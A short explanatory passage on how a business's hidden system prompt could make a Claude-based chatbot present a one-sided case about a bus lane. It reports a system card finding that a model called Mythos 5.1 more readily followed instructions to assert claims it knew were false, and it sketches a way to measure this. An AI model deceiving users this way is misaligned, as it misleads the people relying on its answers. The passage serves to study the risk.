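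The request can also come from a company whose customers never see it. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. If the bus company runs a chatbot with a hidden instruction to defend the lane, a passenger who asks what the lane did may be told only the 8% figure. The Anthropic system card that reports the 98.3% score also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts telling it to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. A researcher could measure this risk by giving a model the bus company's instruction, asking it ordinary questions about the lane, and recording how often it mentions the drivers or says whom it is speaking for.
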